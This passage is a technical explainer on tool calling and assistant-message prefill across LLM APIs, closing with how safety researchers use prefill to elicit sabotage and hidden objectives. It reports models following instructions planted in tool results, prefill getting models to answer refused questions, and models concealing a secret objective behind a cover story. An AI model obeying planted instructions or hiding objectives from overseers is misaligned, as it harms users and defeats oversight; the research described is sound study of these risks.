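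A developer therefore has to consider how much harm a single failure would do. A firmly worded system message is enough to keep the zoology tutor from discussing football, since an occasional lapse does little harm, but it is not enough to protect the answer key for a quiz. In one of OpenAI's tests, the system message contained the answer to a mathematics problem, and users tried to get the tutor to reveal it. GPT-5 Mini withheld the answer in 96% of cases before the hierarchy training and 99% after it. If 200 students each made one attempt at those rates, about eight would get the answer from the original model and two from the trained one, and any of them could pass it on. The developer should keep the answer key out of the request and have ordinary code mark the quiz.

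Models often ignore an instruction not to use any tools, so a developer who wants none used should leave the tool definitions out of the request. If the tutor needs a tool that reads student records, the code behind the tool should check which student is logged in and return only that student's data, regardless of what the model's tool call contains. For an agent that reads web pages or email, the developer should also test the specific model with planted instructions, because how well a model upholds the system message against users is a poor guide to how it handles tool results. Grok 4.20 upheld the system message in 92.7% of conflicts with users but followed the planted instruction in more than a third of conflicts with tools.

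## One tool call in several APIs and templates

To look up the weather, a language model has to generate a text request in a format that the surrounding software recognises. The application runs the lookup and adds the output to the conversation, and many models will follow instructions that a stranger has planted in that output. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use this loop, but they assign the output different roles.

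Suppose a user asks "What's the weather in Paris?" and the application has a function called `get_weather`. OpenAI's *Function calling* divides this exchange into five steps, which take at least two requests. The application sends the question with a definition of the tool, and the model replies with a tool call. The application then runs the function and sends the result in a second request, and the model answers the user.

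### Defining the tool

In OpenAI's Responses API, a short definition looks like this:

```
{"type": "function",
 "name": "get_weather",
 "description": "Looks up how warm it is in a city right now.",
 "parameters": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {"location": {"type": "string"}},
   "required": ["location"],
   "additionalProperties": false},
 "strict": true}
```

The `parameters` field holds a JSON schema, which describes the fields that a JSON object may contain and their types. Anthropic calls the same field `input_schema`.

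The tool definition reaches the model as text. OpenAI inserts it into the system message, in a syntax that the model learned in training, and charges for it as input. Anthropic builds a longer system prompt around it, according to Anthropic's *Define tools*. This prompt contains an introduction to the tools, instructions for formatting a call, the definitions, and then the developer's own system instructions. A developer who loads tool descriptions from someone else's server therefore lets that server's owner write part of the system prompt.

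OpenAI advises developers to leave out any argument that the application already has, such as the identity of a logged-in user, so that the model can't fill it in wrongly.

### The call and the result in each API

OpenAI's older Chat Completions API returns the call inside an assistant message, as an entry in a list named `tool_calls`:

```
{"id": "call_1", "type": "function",
 "function": {"name": "get_weather", "arguments": "{\"location\": \"Paris\"}"}}
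```

The arguments are JSON inside a string, so the application has to decode them before it can run the function. It then adds the assistant message to the history, followed by the result:

```
{"role": "tool", "tool_call_id": "call_1", "content": "15 degrees"}
```

The Responses API uses a list of typed items. The call is a `function_call` item, and the result is an item with no role at all:

```
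{"type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "call_1", "output": "15 degrees"}
```

Tool calls no longer work in both APIs for every model. GPT-6 Astra supports them only in the Responses API, so an application built on Chat Completions needs new code to use tools with that model.

Claude's reply is an assistant message whose content is a list of blocks. It may begin with a text block telling the user that Claude will check the weather, followed by a `tool_use` block with an ID, the tool's name and the arguments. As Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains, the application returns the result in a user message:

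```
{"role": "user", "content": [
  {"type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "toolu_1", "content": "15 degrees"}]}
```

Google's `generateContent` interface is similar. In the example code from Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*, the model returns a `functionCall` part, and the application sends a `functionResponse` part with the role user. Google has dropped the role in its newer Interactions API, where the call and the result are separate steps, as they are in OpenAI's Responses API.

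| API | Call | Result | Role on the result | Field linking it to the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Chat Completions | `tool_calls` entry | Message | tool | `tool_call_id` |
| OpenAI Responses | `function_call` item | `function_call_output` item | None | `call_id` |
| Anthropic Messages | `tool_use` block | `tool_result` block | user | `tool_use_id` |
| Gemini `generateContent` | `functionCall` part | `functionResponse` part | user | `id` |
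| Gemini Interactions | `function_call` step | `function_result` step | None | `call_id` |

### The same call as tokens

Hosted APIs hide what the model actually generates, but open-weight models show it. This is the Paris call in the format of Moonshot's Kimi K2, which vLLM describes in its account of debugging the model:

| Part of the sequence | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Token that opens an assistant message, the word "assistant", a token that separates role and content | Chat template, as the generation prompt |
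| Token that opens the section for tool calls | Model |
| Token that opens one call | Model |
| `functions.get_weather:0` | Model |
| Token that opens the arguments | Model |
| `{"location": "Paris"}` | Model |
| Tokens that close the call, the section and the message | Model |

The ID contains the function's name and ends with the number of the call. The name has no separate field, so the server has to extract it from the ID to build the `tool_calls` entry that the application expects. On the second request, the template renders this call again as history and adds the result and a new generation prompt. The model then writes its answer.

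### Who speaks in a tool result

Two of the five interfaces send "15 degrees" in a user message, although the user never wrote it. Anthropic's *Implement tool use* contrasts this design with APIs that have a special tool or function role. In Anthropic's format, user messages contain what the application supplies, and assistant messages contain what Anthropic supplies. Anthropic runs web search on its own servers, so the results go in the assistant message. If the developer's code fetched the same web page, it would reach Claude in a user message. Since either role can contain tool output, the model has to identify it by the block type.

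Software that looks for the user's latest question must check a message's type as well as its role. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* says that a turn begins with the latest user message that isn't a function response. Qwen 3's template uses the same rule to select which reasoning to keep.

With a hosted model, the role in the JSON may differ from the role in the token sequence. Qwen's public template writes tool results into the token sequence as user messages. Giving tool results the user label may have contributed to Qwen 3 235B's very low score for resisting planted instructions in HiddenLayer's benchmark, but the benchmark didn't vary the encoding, so weak training could explain the score just as well.

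### Parallel calls and rejected orders

If the user asks about Paris and Bogotá, the model can request both lookups in one reply. The application may receive the answer for Bogotá first, but the IDs match each temperature to its city. Google matches results by ID, so it accepts them in any order.

All the calls must still come before all the results. If the application rewrites the history as first call, first result, second call, second result, Google Cloud returns an error. Calls that the Gemini API did not generate, such as those in a conversation that began with another company's model, lack the signature that Gemini attaches to its own reasoning. Developers can set a value that skips the signature check, but Google Cloud calls this a last resort because it makes the model perform worse.

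Anthropic's rules are stricter. The results must come in the next message, before any text. Putting a text block such as "Here are the results:" before the first result causes an error, but it is allowed after the last one. If a result is missing, the API returns an error saying that it found `tool_use` IDs "without `tool_result` blocks immediately after", according to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use*.

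Every call needs a result, even if the application never ran it. If Claude asks for two file operations and the application skips the second because the first failed, Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* tells developers to return a result for the second anyway, with `is_error` set to true and a note that the application did not execute it. Developers using OpenAI's API can limit the model to one call per turn by setting `parallel_tool_calls` to false.

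Applications also use `is_error` to report ordinary failures. If the weather service is down, Claude can tell the user. If Claude left out the location, it usually corrects the call and retries two or three times before apologising.

### Turning the text back into a call

Developers once did this parsing themselves. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* describes a format in which Claude wrote its call between two tags, and the developer registered the closing tag as a stop sequence. The developer's code then read the call from the text, ran the function, and sent the output back between another pair of tags.

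Providers now parse tool calls on their servers, but the model still writes them as text. Anthropic's software builds a system prompt that tells Claude its output need not be valid XML, because the software reads it with regular expressions, which are patterns for finding pieces of text.

A parser can fail on a call that is clear to a reader. vLLM's parser for Kimi K2 extracted the function's name by splitting the ID at the full stop and the colon, so `functions.search:2` gave "search". Sometimes the model wrote only `search:2`, and the parser raised an error because there was no full stop, then discarded the call.

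The model had usually copied the shorter form from the conversation history, for example when another system had produced the earlier calls. Moonshot's own API prevents this by renaming all the old IDs before the model receives them, and vLLM recommends that other hosts do the same. Applications that move a conversation from one model to another are especially prone to this fault, because the new model can copy the format of the old IDs even when each message is valid.

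### Moonshot's tests of other hosts

Any company can host an open-weight model and sell access to it. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, Moonshot explains that it found Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across these vendors and that customers had no easy way to check, so it published a test. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a fixed set of prompts to a vendor and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's API. The comparison covers why each reply ended and which tool calls it contained.

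One measure is whether the vendor's model calls tools on the same occasions. Let TP be the number of prompts on which both call a tool, FP the number on which only the vendor's model does, and FN the number on which only Moonshot's does. Then:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

After the repairs to Kimi K2's template, vLLM reached a precision of 81.96%, a recall of 85.24% and an F1 of 83.57%. Some of the disagreement must be chance, because token sampling is random. Moonshot's standard and Turbo services also differed from each other, with 1,286 and 1,301 calls.

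The other measure is whether the calls fit the tool's schema. vLLM failed on 318 of 1,325 calls (24%), while neither of Moonshot's services failed on any. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and part of it probably comes from Moonshot's restricted generation, which vLLM lacked.

Moonshot later tested vendors of Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, on 15 November 2025. In *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot reports "significant differences" in tool calling between vendors and warns that customers who choose by price and speed may overlook them. Moonshot competes with these vendors, so it has an interest in showing their faults, but anyone can run the test.

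A newer version, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, came out with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 and also tests general ability. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* gives the official API's scores as a reference: 91.0 on OCRBench (reading text in images), 98.4 on AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and 78.8 on MMMU Pro Vision (questions about images). Comparing a host's scores with these can reveal errors that don't affect tool calls, such as faulty image processing.

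Some applications repair malformed calls instead of rejecting them. The programmer Armin Ronacher found that Claude Code's client software accepts alternative parameter names, converts values to the right type and removes unknown fields, usually silently. Ronacher argues that if Anthropic trains its models in similar software, a slightly wrong call still completes the task and earns a reward, so training does little to teach the model the exact format. Such a model would do worse in applications that make no repairs. This explanation is a conjecture about Anthropic's training, but developers can check for the problem by counting failed calls in their own applications.

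### Forcing a call

The `tool_choice` setting controls whether the model may or must call a tool. With `auto`, the default, the model decides, and `none` forbids calls. OpenAI's `required` and Anthropic's and Google's `any` force at least one call. OpenAI and Anthropic also let developers specify which tool the model must call.

Anthropic has forced tool calls by prefilling the assistant's message with the start of a call, which the model then continues. Claude can't first explain what it is about to do, even if the user asks it to, because the message already begins with the call. In Kimi K2's format, the equivalent would be to extend the generation prompt with the tokens that open the tool-call section and the call, then `functions.get_weather:0` and the token that opens the arguments. These added tokens are y₁ to yₖ in the notation of the first section, and the model generates only the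 arguments and the closing tokens.

Anthropic's reasoning models have differed in whether they accept forced tool calls. Anthropic never allowed forced calls with extended thinking, an older mode in which developers could switch reasoning on, and an early model called Claude Mythos Preview rejected them altogether. Claude Fable 5 accepted them, even though it always reasons. With Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September 2026, forced calls began to return an error: `type "tool" and "any" are not supported for this model`. The same restriction came with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms that it also applies to those two models, which were released in November.

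Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* explains that a forced call would skip the reasoning, and the model would work out its answer inside the arguments, which makes them worse. For example, the `location` field might contain a discussion of which Paris the user meant.

This explains the restriction on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which always reason. It is less convincing for Sonnet 5.5, which rejects forced calls even though developers can switch off its reasoning at the start of a reply. OpenAI still offers `required` and lists no exception for its reasoning models. In principle, a server could let the model finish reasoning before forcing the call. So the restriction probably comes as much from how Anthropic forced calls as from any basic conflict between forced calls and reasoning.

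The change also affected developers who had never used Anthropic's setting directly. LiteLLM, which translates requests between providers, converts OpenAI's `required` into Anthropic's `any`. An application written for OpenAI's API could force tool calls on Fable 5 through LiteLLM, but the same request fails on Fable 5.1.

### What a strict schema guarantees

Anthropic recommends `auto` together with strict tool use as a replacement. A forced call fixes the first tokens of the reply. A strict schema instead restricts the choice of tokens throughout the arguments. Let Aₜ be the set of tokens that the schema allows at position t, given the arguments so far. The server sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

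p′(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) = p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / Σ p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) if yₜ is in Aₜ, and 0 otherwise

The sum runs over all tokens v in Aₜ. Suppose the weather tool also has a `units` field that allows only "celsius" and "fahrenheit", and that each word is one token. If the model gives 60% to celsius, 30% to fahrenheit and 10% to kelvin, the server removes kelvin and raises celsius to 67% and fahrenheit to 33%.

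With a strict schema, the arguments in a tool call always have the right form, but they can still be wrong. For example, the schema accepts "Bogotá" as a location even if the user asked about Paris. A strict schema also has no effect if the model answers in plain text without calling the tool.

In strict mode, OpenAI requires a tool's schema to list every field as required and to forbid additional fields. Developers can represent an optional field by allowing it to be null. The Responses API tries to convert a schema to this form unless the developer opts out, and falls back to non-strict generation if it can't. Chat Completions uses non-strict generation unless the developer asks for strict mode. With default settings, the same tool can therefore produce more invalid calls in Chat Completions than in the Responses API.

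Before September, developers could combine `any` with strict tool use, which guaranteed both a call and valid arguments. On Fable 5.1, they can guarantee only valid arguments. Anthropic suggests requesting the call with an instruction such as "Use the `get_weather` tool to answer", which it says the model follows reliably. The application should still check for a missing call. Developers who forced a call only to obtain JSON can instead use structured outputs, which apply the schema to the reply itself. Organisations that manage their own encryption keys cannot use strict tools or structured outputs on Fable 5.2, so their code must validate the arguments.

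### Adding and withdrawing tools

Suppose the zoology tutor has a tool for fetching web pages, and the developer wants to disable it during the timed quiz. Removing it from the `tools` list would invalidate the prompt cache for the whole conversation. On Fable 5.2, the next request would also fail if it included reasoning from earlier turns.

Since 24 July 2026, Anthropic has offered another way, still in beta. The developer leaves the list alone and appends a system message:

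```
{"role": "system", "content": [
  {"type": "tool_removal",
   "tool": {"type": "tool_reference", "name": "fetch_page"}}]}
```

After the quiz, a `tool_addition` block makes the tool available again. Developers can also withhold a tool from the start by declaring it with `defer_loading: true`, then add it when they need it.

At first, these blocks could only refer to tools in the original list. Since 22 September, a `tool_addition` block can contain a complete definition, so an application can add a database tool that was unknown when the conversation began. If a tool of the same type already has that name, the new definition replaces the old one from that point on. Anthropic allows up to 10,000 tools defined after the first user message, with at most 4 MB of definitions. OpenAI suggests starting a turn with fewer than 20 functions for accuracy, so few applications should come near 10,000.

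Developers can also add all the tools of an outside server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. The server's owner may change the list of tools at any time, so Anthropic's software records the list in the assistant's message. Later requests use this copy as long as the application sends it back. On Fable 5.2, a list that changed between requests would count as an edit to the history.

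OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting limits a request to some of the listed tools without changing the list, so the cache remains usable. On Anthropic's API, changing `tool_choice` makes the server process the messages again. Both companies also offer tool search, which lets the model find and load deferred tools itself. In OpenAI's version, the model can also write a program that calls several tools, but according to OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the model has to load them beforehand because a running program can't search for more.

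Withdrawing a tool leaves earlier calls to it in the history, and a model may imitate them. In vLLM's test, Kimi K2 called an image generator that appeared in the history but not in the current request. The tutor's code should therefore block page fetches until the quiz is over, even if the model calls the tool.

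## What developers used prefill for

Anthropic forced tool calls by writing the start of the call for the model. Developers could start an ordinary reply the same way by ending the message list with an unfinished assistant message. Anthropic's guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, whose sample code uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recommended this for controlling the format of a reply, skipping introductions and keeping Claude in character. Anthropic's newest models reject prefills, but several other companies still accept them.

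### A reply that starts with a brace

Suppose a shop's software needs the details of a product from its description. In Anthropic's example, the user message asks for the name, size, price and color of a smart home device as a JSON object. Without a prefill, Claude writes an introductory sentence, puts the JSON in a code block, then explains what it has extracted and offers further help. A person can use this reply, but a program that expects JSON fails on the first word. The developer therefore adds one more message to the list:

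```
{"role": "assistant", "content": "{"}
```

Claude continues with the first field and stops after the closing brace. The program puts the opening brace back and parses the result.

Some invented probabilities show why one token makes such a difference. Suppose that without a prefill, the model's reply can begin in three ways:

| First token | Probability | Chance that the whole reply is then valid JSON |
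|---|---|---|
| "Here", the start of an introduction | 70% | 0% |
| The marker that opens a code block | 22% | 0% |
| `{` | 8% | 95% |

Without a prefill, the chance of a usable reply is 0.70 × 0 + 0.22 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.95 = 7.6%. With `{` as the prefill, it is 95%. The prefill raises the chance only by ruling out the first two rows. It doesn't make the model better at writing JSON, since the last row already had a 95% chance of a usable reply.

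A longer prefill determines more of the output. Hugging Face uses `{"name": "`, which sets the first field's name and leaves the model to fill in the value. Later fields are harder to control. In Anthropic's example, the user asks for the color, but Claude calls the field `colors`, with or without the prefill, because the device comes in two colors. A program looking for `color` would find nothing. To set that name with a prefill, the developer would have to write out everything before it, including the values Claude was supposed to extract.

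A prefill doesn't control how the reply ends, either. In an example from Alibaba Cloud's *Partial mode*, a user wants a social media post about a photo, and the developer starts the post with "I found a hidden gem of a coffee shop today". The Qwen model finishes the post, then adds a sentence expressing hope that the user likes the text. An application that published the reply automatically would publish that sentence too.

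Developers can get code without an explanation by combining prefill with a stop sequence. *Assistant Message Prefilling*, by the open-weight model host Groq, suggests using the opening marker of a Python code block as the prefill and the closing marker as the stop sequence. The model then starts with the first line of code, and generation ends before the model can explain what it wrote.

### Characters, languages and labels

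Anthropic also describes a conversation in which Claude has played Sherlock Holmes for fifty turns. The user sends a picture of a muddy shoe and asks what Holmes deduces about its owner. In the first version, Claude begins "As an AI assistant" and drops the character. In the second, the developer prefills `[Sherlock Holmes]`, and Claude deduces that the owner is a doctor who lives in Whitechapel. Anthropic labels the second version "with role prompting", so part of the improvement may come from a description of Holmes in the `system` field.

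Moonshot AI's *Use Kimi API's Partial Mode* describes a separate field for prefilling a name. The developer adds `"name": "Kelsier"` to an otherwise empty assistant message, and the name becomes part of the text that the model continues.

Mistral AI prefilled replies with "Shakespeare:" and gave no other instructions. Its model sometimes wrote whole dialogues instead of one reply, probably because lines in a play also start with a name and a colon. The company's *Prefix Use Cases* fixes this with an instruction in the system message to write a single reply without comments. An application can then choose Shakespeare, Einstein or Batman at random each turn by changing the prefill.

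Mistral also uses prefill to set the language. Some models switch to the user's language even when the system message specifies French. Starting the reply with the French for "Here is your answer in French:" makes this much less likely. In another test, a prefill of three French words meaning "French pirate assistant" replaced the entire system message, which saved input tokens. But Mistral warns that a prefill alone can produce unpredictable answers with invented comments, and recommends keeping some instructions.

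One of Mistral's examples uses prefill to defend against users who try to override the system message. The reply starts with a promise to answer with care and respect, so the promise comes after any such attempt. Mistral notes that the same method can make a model answer questions it would normally refuse, as discussed in a later section.

For classification, the developer writes everything up to the label, as in the ant question from the first section. This works well when the labels are letters, but less well when they are words. After "Sentiment:", a model might write "positive" or "Positive", or begin "very positive", so the developer's code has to handle all three.

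### Finishing a reply that ran out of tokens

Developers used prefill to continue replies that the API had cut off at the request's token limit. In Alibaba's example, Qwen has a limit of 40 tokens for a science fiction story and stops mid-sentence after `a planet named "`, and the API gives the reason as `length`. The application puts the unfinished story in an assistant message and sends the conversation again with a higher limit. Qwen continues with the planet's name, "Eden Star", and the application joins the two parts.

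A prefill lets the model continue an unfinished reply in the same message. This avoids the repeated sentence or opening remark that the model might produce if the developer sent a user message asking it to continue. A prefill also lets a chat program offer a button that resumes a reply the user has stopped.

### Openings that make the answer worse

A model that writes out its working can use each step in the next one. The prefill "The answer is (" removes that opportunity by making the model give its answer immediately. This hardly matters for the ant question, which only requires recalling a Latin name, but it matters for a calculation with several steps.

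Experiments on a related method suggest that imposing a format too early can reduce accuracy on some tasks. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a method in which the model writes freely until a trigger appears, after which the software allows only text that fits the required format. When the trigger came too early and cut the reasoning short, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was more than 30% lower than when the model could finish reasoning. On classification tasks the difference was minimal. A developer who needs a fixed format for a difficult question should therefore let the model reason first, or prefill the start of the reasoning instead of the answer.

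A prefill can also commit the model to a claim. In Anthropic's sample code, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour, and the prefill has Claude answer that if it had to pick, "it would be green because". Claude then has to give reasons for green. This is harmless, but the same can happen with facts. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* asks who won the World Cup in 2022 and prefills "Argentina", which is correct. If the developer had written "France", the model would most likely have continued with a sentence about France's victory, because text that opens with an answer usually goes on to support it. A capable model may correct the error, but only after its reply has given the wrong answer.

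The model may also add its own claims to make the opening fit. When Mistral prefilled a reply to a greeting with "I'm kind", the model continued "and new here, so please bear with me if I make any mistakes", although nothing in the request indicated that it was new.

The last problem comes from tokenisation. Anthropic rejects prefills that end in a space, but other endings also cause trouble. *Feature request*, a post on Groq's forum, gives the example of a prefill that ends with `def quicksort(values)`. In Python, a colon usually comes next, and the model usually writes the closing bracket and colon as one token. Because the prefill already includes the bracket, the model can't use that token and may add a return type instead of the colon.

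The post proposes a remedy called token healing. The software removes the last token or tokens of the prefill and lets the model generate that part again, allowing only tokens that match the removed text. The model can then choose the combined token. Without token healing, developers have to find by trial and error where to end a prefill. Groq says that adding a line break improves results on some models. Alibaba's code example also ends in a line break, and Qwen then writes the indentation of the next line.

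### Prefill and structured outputs

Developers who used prefill to get JSON can often use structured outputs instead. At each position in the reply, the server rules out every token that would break the developer's schema. Strict mode does the same for tool arguments only.

Suppose the schema for the smart home device requires the fields `name`, `size`, `price` and `color`, all of them text, and forbids others:

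| Position in the reply | With `{` as the prefill | With the schema |
|---|---|---|
| First character | The developer has written `{` | The model can only write `{` |
| Field names | The model chooses, so `colors` is possible | The model can only use the four names |
| Values | The model can write anything | The model can write any text in quotation marks |
| After the closing brace | The model can add a remark | The model can only end the reply |

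A prefill is a special case of masking in which the rules allow exactly one token at each of the first k positions and any token after that. A JSON schema constrains the output to the end, but it can't be used to maintain a character's voice or resume an interrupted story, so it replaces only some uses of prefill.

The guarantee also depends on the reply being complete. If the model reaches the token limit before finishing, it leaves a fragment that no program can parse. The "JSON mode" of some APIs guarantees less, because it requires valid JSON but not particular fields. According to DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, developers must also ask for JSON in a system or user message. If the output can't be recognised as JSON, DeepSeek's API replaces the offending text with spaces, so the reply may look empty even though the API reports a normal ending.

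Neither method checks whether the values are right. In Moonshot AI's *Partial Mode*, a description of the "DaMi SmartHome Mini" yields valid JSON with the name "SmartHome Mini", which leaves out the brand, "DaMi". A schema that accepts any text would not have caught the omission.

Masking can change which answer the model gives. Suppose a help desk sorts messages into "urgent" and "not urgent", and for one message the model would write "not sure" with a probability of 50%, "urgent" with 30% and "not urgent" with 20%. The software masks one token at a time. The first token is "not" 70% of the time, and the software allows it because a valid label starts that way. It then allows only "urgent" to follow. The model therefore answers "not urgent" 70% of the time, although "urgent" was the more likely of the two labels before masking.

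The developer can largely prevent this by listing the two labels in the prompt, which makes "not sure" rare. This fits *Constrained Decoding* (2026), which argues that masking should do no harm when the prompt and the expected format agree with the rules, because it then removes only invalid replies. In experiments that met this condition, models consistently did better with masking than without it.

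*The Format Tax* (2026) made a different comparison, between structured replies and free text, so its results only seem to contradict this. It tested ten models on mathematics, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing. Most open-weight models were less accurate when they had to give structured replies, whether or not the software masked tokens, so much of the loss in accuracy comes from asking a model to reason inside a format. Recent closed models lost almost no accuracy. Letting the model reason freely first recovered most of the loss.

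Schema constraints affect small models most. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that following a schema takes up a substantial part of the capacity of models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. These models can then produce a "wrong answer, valid schema", which is harder to notice than broken JSON. A prefilled brace should have a similar effect, because it also makes the model start the object before it has reasoned. Structured outputs are therefore the better choice for extracting data where they are available, with room to reason first if the task needs it. Moonshot advises against combining its version of prefill with JSON mode because the results may be unexpected.

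### Models that reason first

A prefill puts answer text at the start of the model's turn, where a reasoning model would put its reasoning. Anthropic never supported prefill with extended thinking, and Alibaba allows it only on models with reasoning switched off.

Moonshot and DeepSeek instead let the developer supply both parts of the turn, with the reasoning in `reasoning_content` and the answer in `content`. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reasons by default, so a developer who wants to continue one of its unfinished replies has to send back the reasoning along with the partial answer. Reasoning also counts towards the token limit. If K3 reaches the limit while still reasoning, `content` is empty, and a second request starts from scratch. Moonshot therefore recommends setting the limit high enough for K3 to finish reasoning before reaching it.

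An open-weight model's chat template may prevent prefilling. The template for QwQ closes every message, so the model treats a prefill as an earlier reply. *Allow prefilling assistant message*, by tomasmcm, proposed a template that leaves the last assistant message open. A separate program can then use prefills to limit how long QwQ reasons, by much the same method as Qwen's thinking budget.

llama.cpp used to reject prefills on reasoning models. In May 2026, ServeurpersoCom (2026), in *server, webui*, proposed removing that restriction so that the program's "Continue" button would work on them. If the saved message contains only reasoning, the new code leaves the reasoning section open. If it also contains part of an answer, the code closes the reasoning section first and the model continues the answer. ServeurpersoCom noticed that a space or line break might go missing where the two parts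 meet, which would slightly distort what the model generates next. The release notes, *server, webui*, exclude models such as gpt-oss, whose channels need more than a pair of tags.

### Parameters in December 2026

In a test of llama.cpp, the message list contained only the assistant message "My name is". By default, the model continued with "Rohan". With prefill switched off, it replied that the user seemed to be about to start a conversation. Most providers therefore have a parameter that tells the server to continue the last message:

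| Provider or program | How to request a prefill | Details |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | `"prefix": true` in the last message | In beta, at a separate API address |
| Mistral AI | `"prefix": true` in the last message | The reply includes the prefill |
| Moonshot AI | `"partial": true` in the last message | The reply leaves out the prefill |
| Alibaba Cloud | `"partial": true` in the last message | Only with reasoning switched off; the reply leaves out the prefill |
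| Groq | No parameter | The API continues a final assistant message |
| vLLM | `"continue_final_message": true` and `"add_generation_prompt": false` in the request | `"echo": true` adds the prefill to the reply |
| llama.cpp | No parameter, or the same two as vLLM | `--no-prefill-assistant` turns the default off |

vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* lists `add_generation_prompt` as on by default, so developers have to turn it off explicitly. llama.cpp accepts vLLM's parameters even when its own default is off, and returns an error if both are true, according to llama.cpp's *server, webui*.

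Huawei Cloud supports prefill through `prefix` in one of its APIs and through vLLM's two parameters in another. SiliconFlow takes the prefill text in a `prefix` field of the request, outside the message list. LiteLLM lets developers write `"prefix": true` for DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic.

These differences create extra work for developers. In *Add_generation_prompt and continue_final_message parameters*, a thread on Groq's forum, a developer complained that most other providers accept vLLM's parameters but Groq requires custom code. Groq replied that it was considering `continue_final_message`. A mismatch can also go unnoticed. If a server ignores a parameter it doesn't support, the model may start a new reply, and the application will join that reply to the prefill as if it were a continuation.

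A model may support prefill through one API or program but not through another. A user pointed out on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that Moonshot's API has a partial mode, its version of prefill, but the Python program published with Kimi K3's weights does not. The program closes the last assistant message and opens an empty one. Anyone who hosts K3 with that program has to change it to make prefill work.

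On Anthropic's API, the older models that accept a final assistant message do so without a parameter. For Claude 4.6 and later, the agent software described in Agno's *Anthropic Append Trailing User Message* automatically adds a user message with the word "continue" when a conversation ends with an assistant message. This prevents the error these models would otherwise return, but Claude then starts a new message, so the application can no longer count on the two parts joining in mid-sentence.

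## What researchers learn by writing part of a model's reply

Developers prefill a reply to control its form, while safety researchers do it to see how a model continues from an opening it would rarely write itself. If a model began to sabotage its user's project in one session out of 100,000, a researcher would need to run about 100,000 sessions to see one case. The researcher can instead write the first act of sabotage into the model's side of the conversation, start every session from that point, and count how often the model continues the sabotage.

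Researchers also use prefill to obtain information that a model doesn't otherwise reveal. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) cites earlier work in which prefills made the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 discuss political topics it was trained to avoid. In another case, prefills gave auditors hints about a model's hidden objective.

### Drawing out a secret objective

Li and colleagues gave models an ordinary task and a second objective, with orders in the system message to keep the second objective secret. In one task, the model booked flights for conference visitors and had to choose American Airlines even though it was far more expensive. In another, it acted as a tutor and had to get the user's email address.

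After each session, the researchers interrogated the model. They started with a multiple-choice question about whether it had a secret objective, then asked it to complete the sentence "My secret objective is" and to add details. They had divided each objective into three details, such as the name of the airline, and counted a detail as revealed if it came up in at least half of ten interrogations.

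The researchers wrote part of the model's side of the conversation in two ways. For a prefilled turn, they wrote an assistant turn in which the model appeared to choose the option admitting to a secret objective, then let it answer the remaining questions. For a prefilled reply, they wrote the same admission followed by "My secret objective is", and the model continued from there.

They also trained a model to report on itself, using 385 school-level questions. Each question appeared twice in the training data, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replied honestly. None of these 770 examples mentioned secret objectives.

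API limits determined which test researchers could run on each model. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-4.1 but not prefill its replies, while Anthropic allowed prefill on Claude Sonnet 4 but not fine-tuning.

| Model | Method | Details revealed, by task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Questions only | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Prefilled turn | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Self-report training | 28–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Questions only | Up to 40% |
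| Claude Sonnet 4 | Prefilled turn | Up to 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Prefilled reply | 100% |

The prefilled reply scored best, but it was tried only on Claude, which was more forthcoming than GPT-4.1 to begin with. The researchers tried the prefilled turn on both models, and it worked on Claude but failed completely on GPT-4.1, so a prefilled reply might also have done worse on GPT-4.1. An open-weight model would have allowed a direct comparison.

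A prefilled admission can't show whether a model has a secret objective, because the researcher has already written that it does. A model without a secret objective might invent one to complete the sentence. Self-report training avoids this problem. After this training, GPT-4.1 admitted to a secret objective almost every time it had one and falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of interrogations, for an F1 score of 0.98. Without the training, it always denied having one and scored 0.

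Prefill also worked less well when the system message supplied a harmless cover story. Claude mentioned the cover story in almost every interrogation with a prefilled reply, and the share of true details fell by 40–48% on three of the four tasks. It often completed the prefilled sentence about its objective with the cover story, made up further details, and corrected itself only in its last answer. The trained GPT-4.1 gave the cover story in 10–32% of interrogations and revealed as many true details as before on three tasks.

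Confessing required the model to disobey the system message, and the training also made it more disobedient in general. In a separate test of conflicts between system and user instructions, it followed the system message 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this disobedience contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause. The result may also not carry over to objectives that a model learns in training rather than from its instructions.

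In another version of the training, the model learned to produce only the admissions, although the false answers were still in the conversation. It then revealed no details on any task. The model apparently learned much less from admitting to mistakes that someone else had written in its name than from admitting to its own.

### Asking a model whether it meant a word

The token sequence doesn't record who wrote each word, but a model may still have some evidence of it. Before each word, the model's activations contain a prediction of what comes next, and the model can use those activations when it processes later text. A word that a person inserted will often match the prediction poorly.

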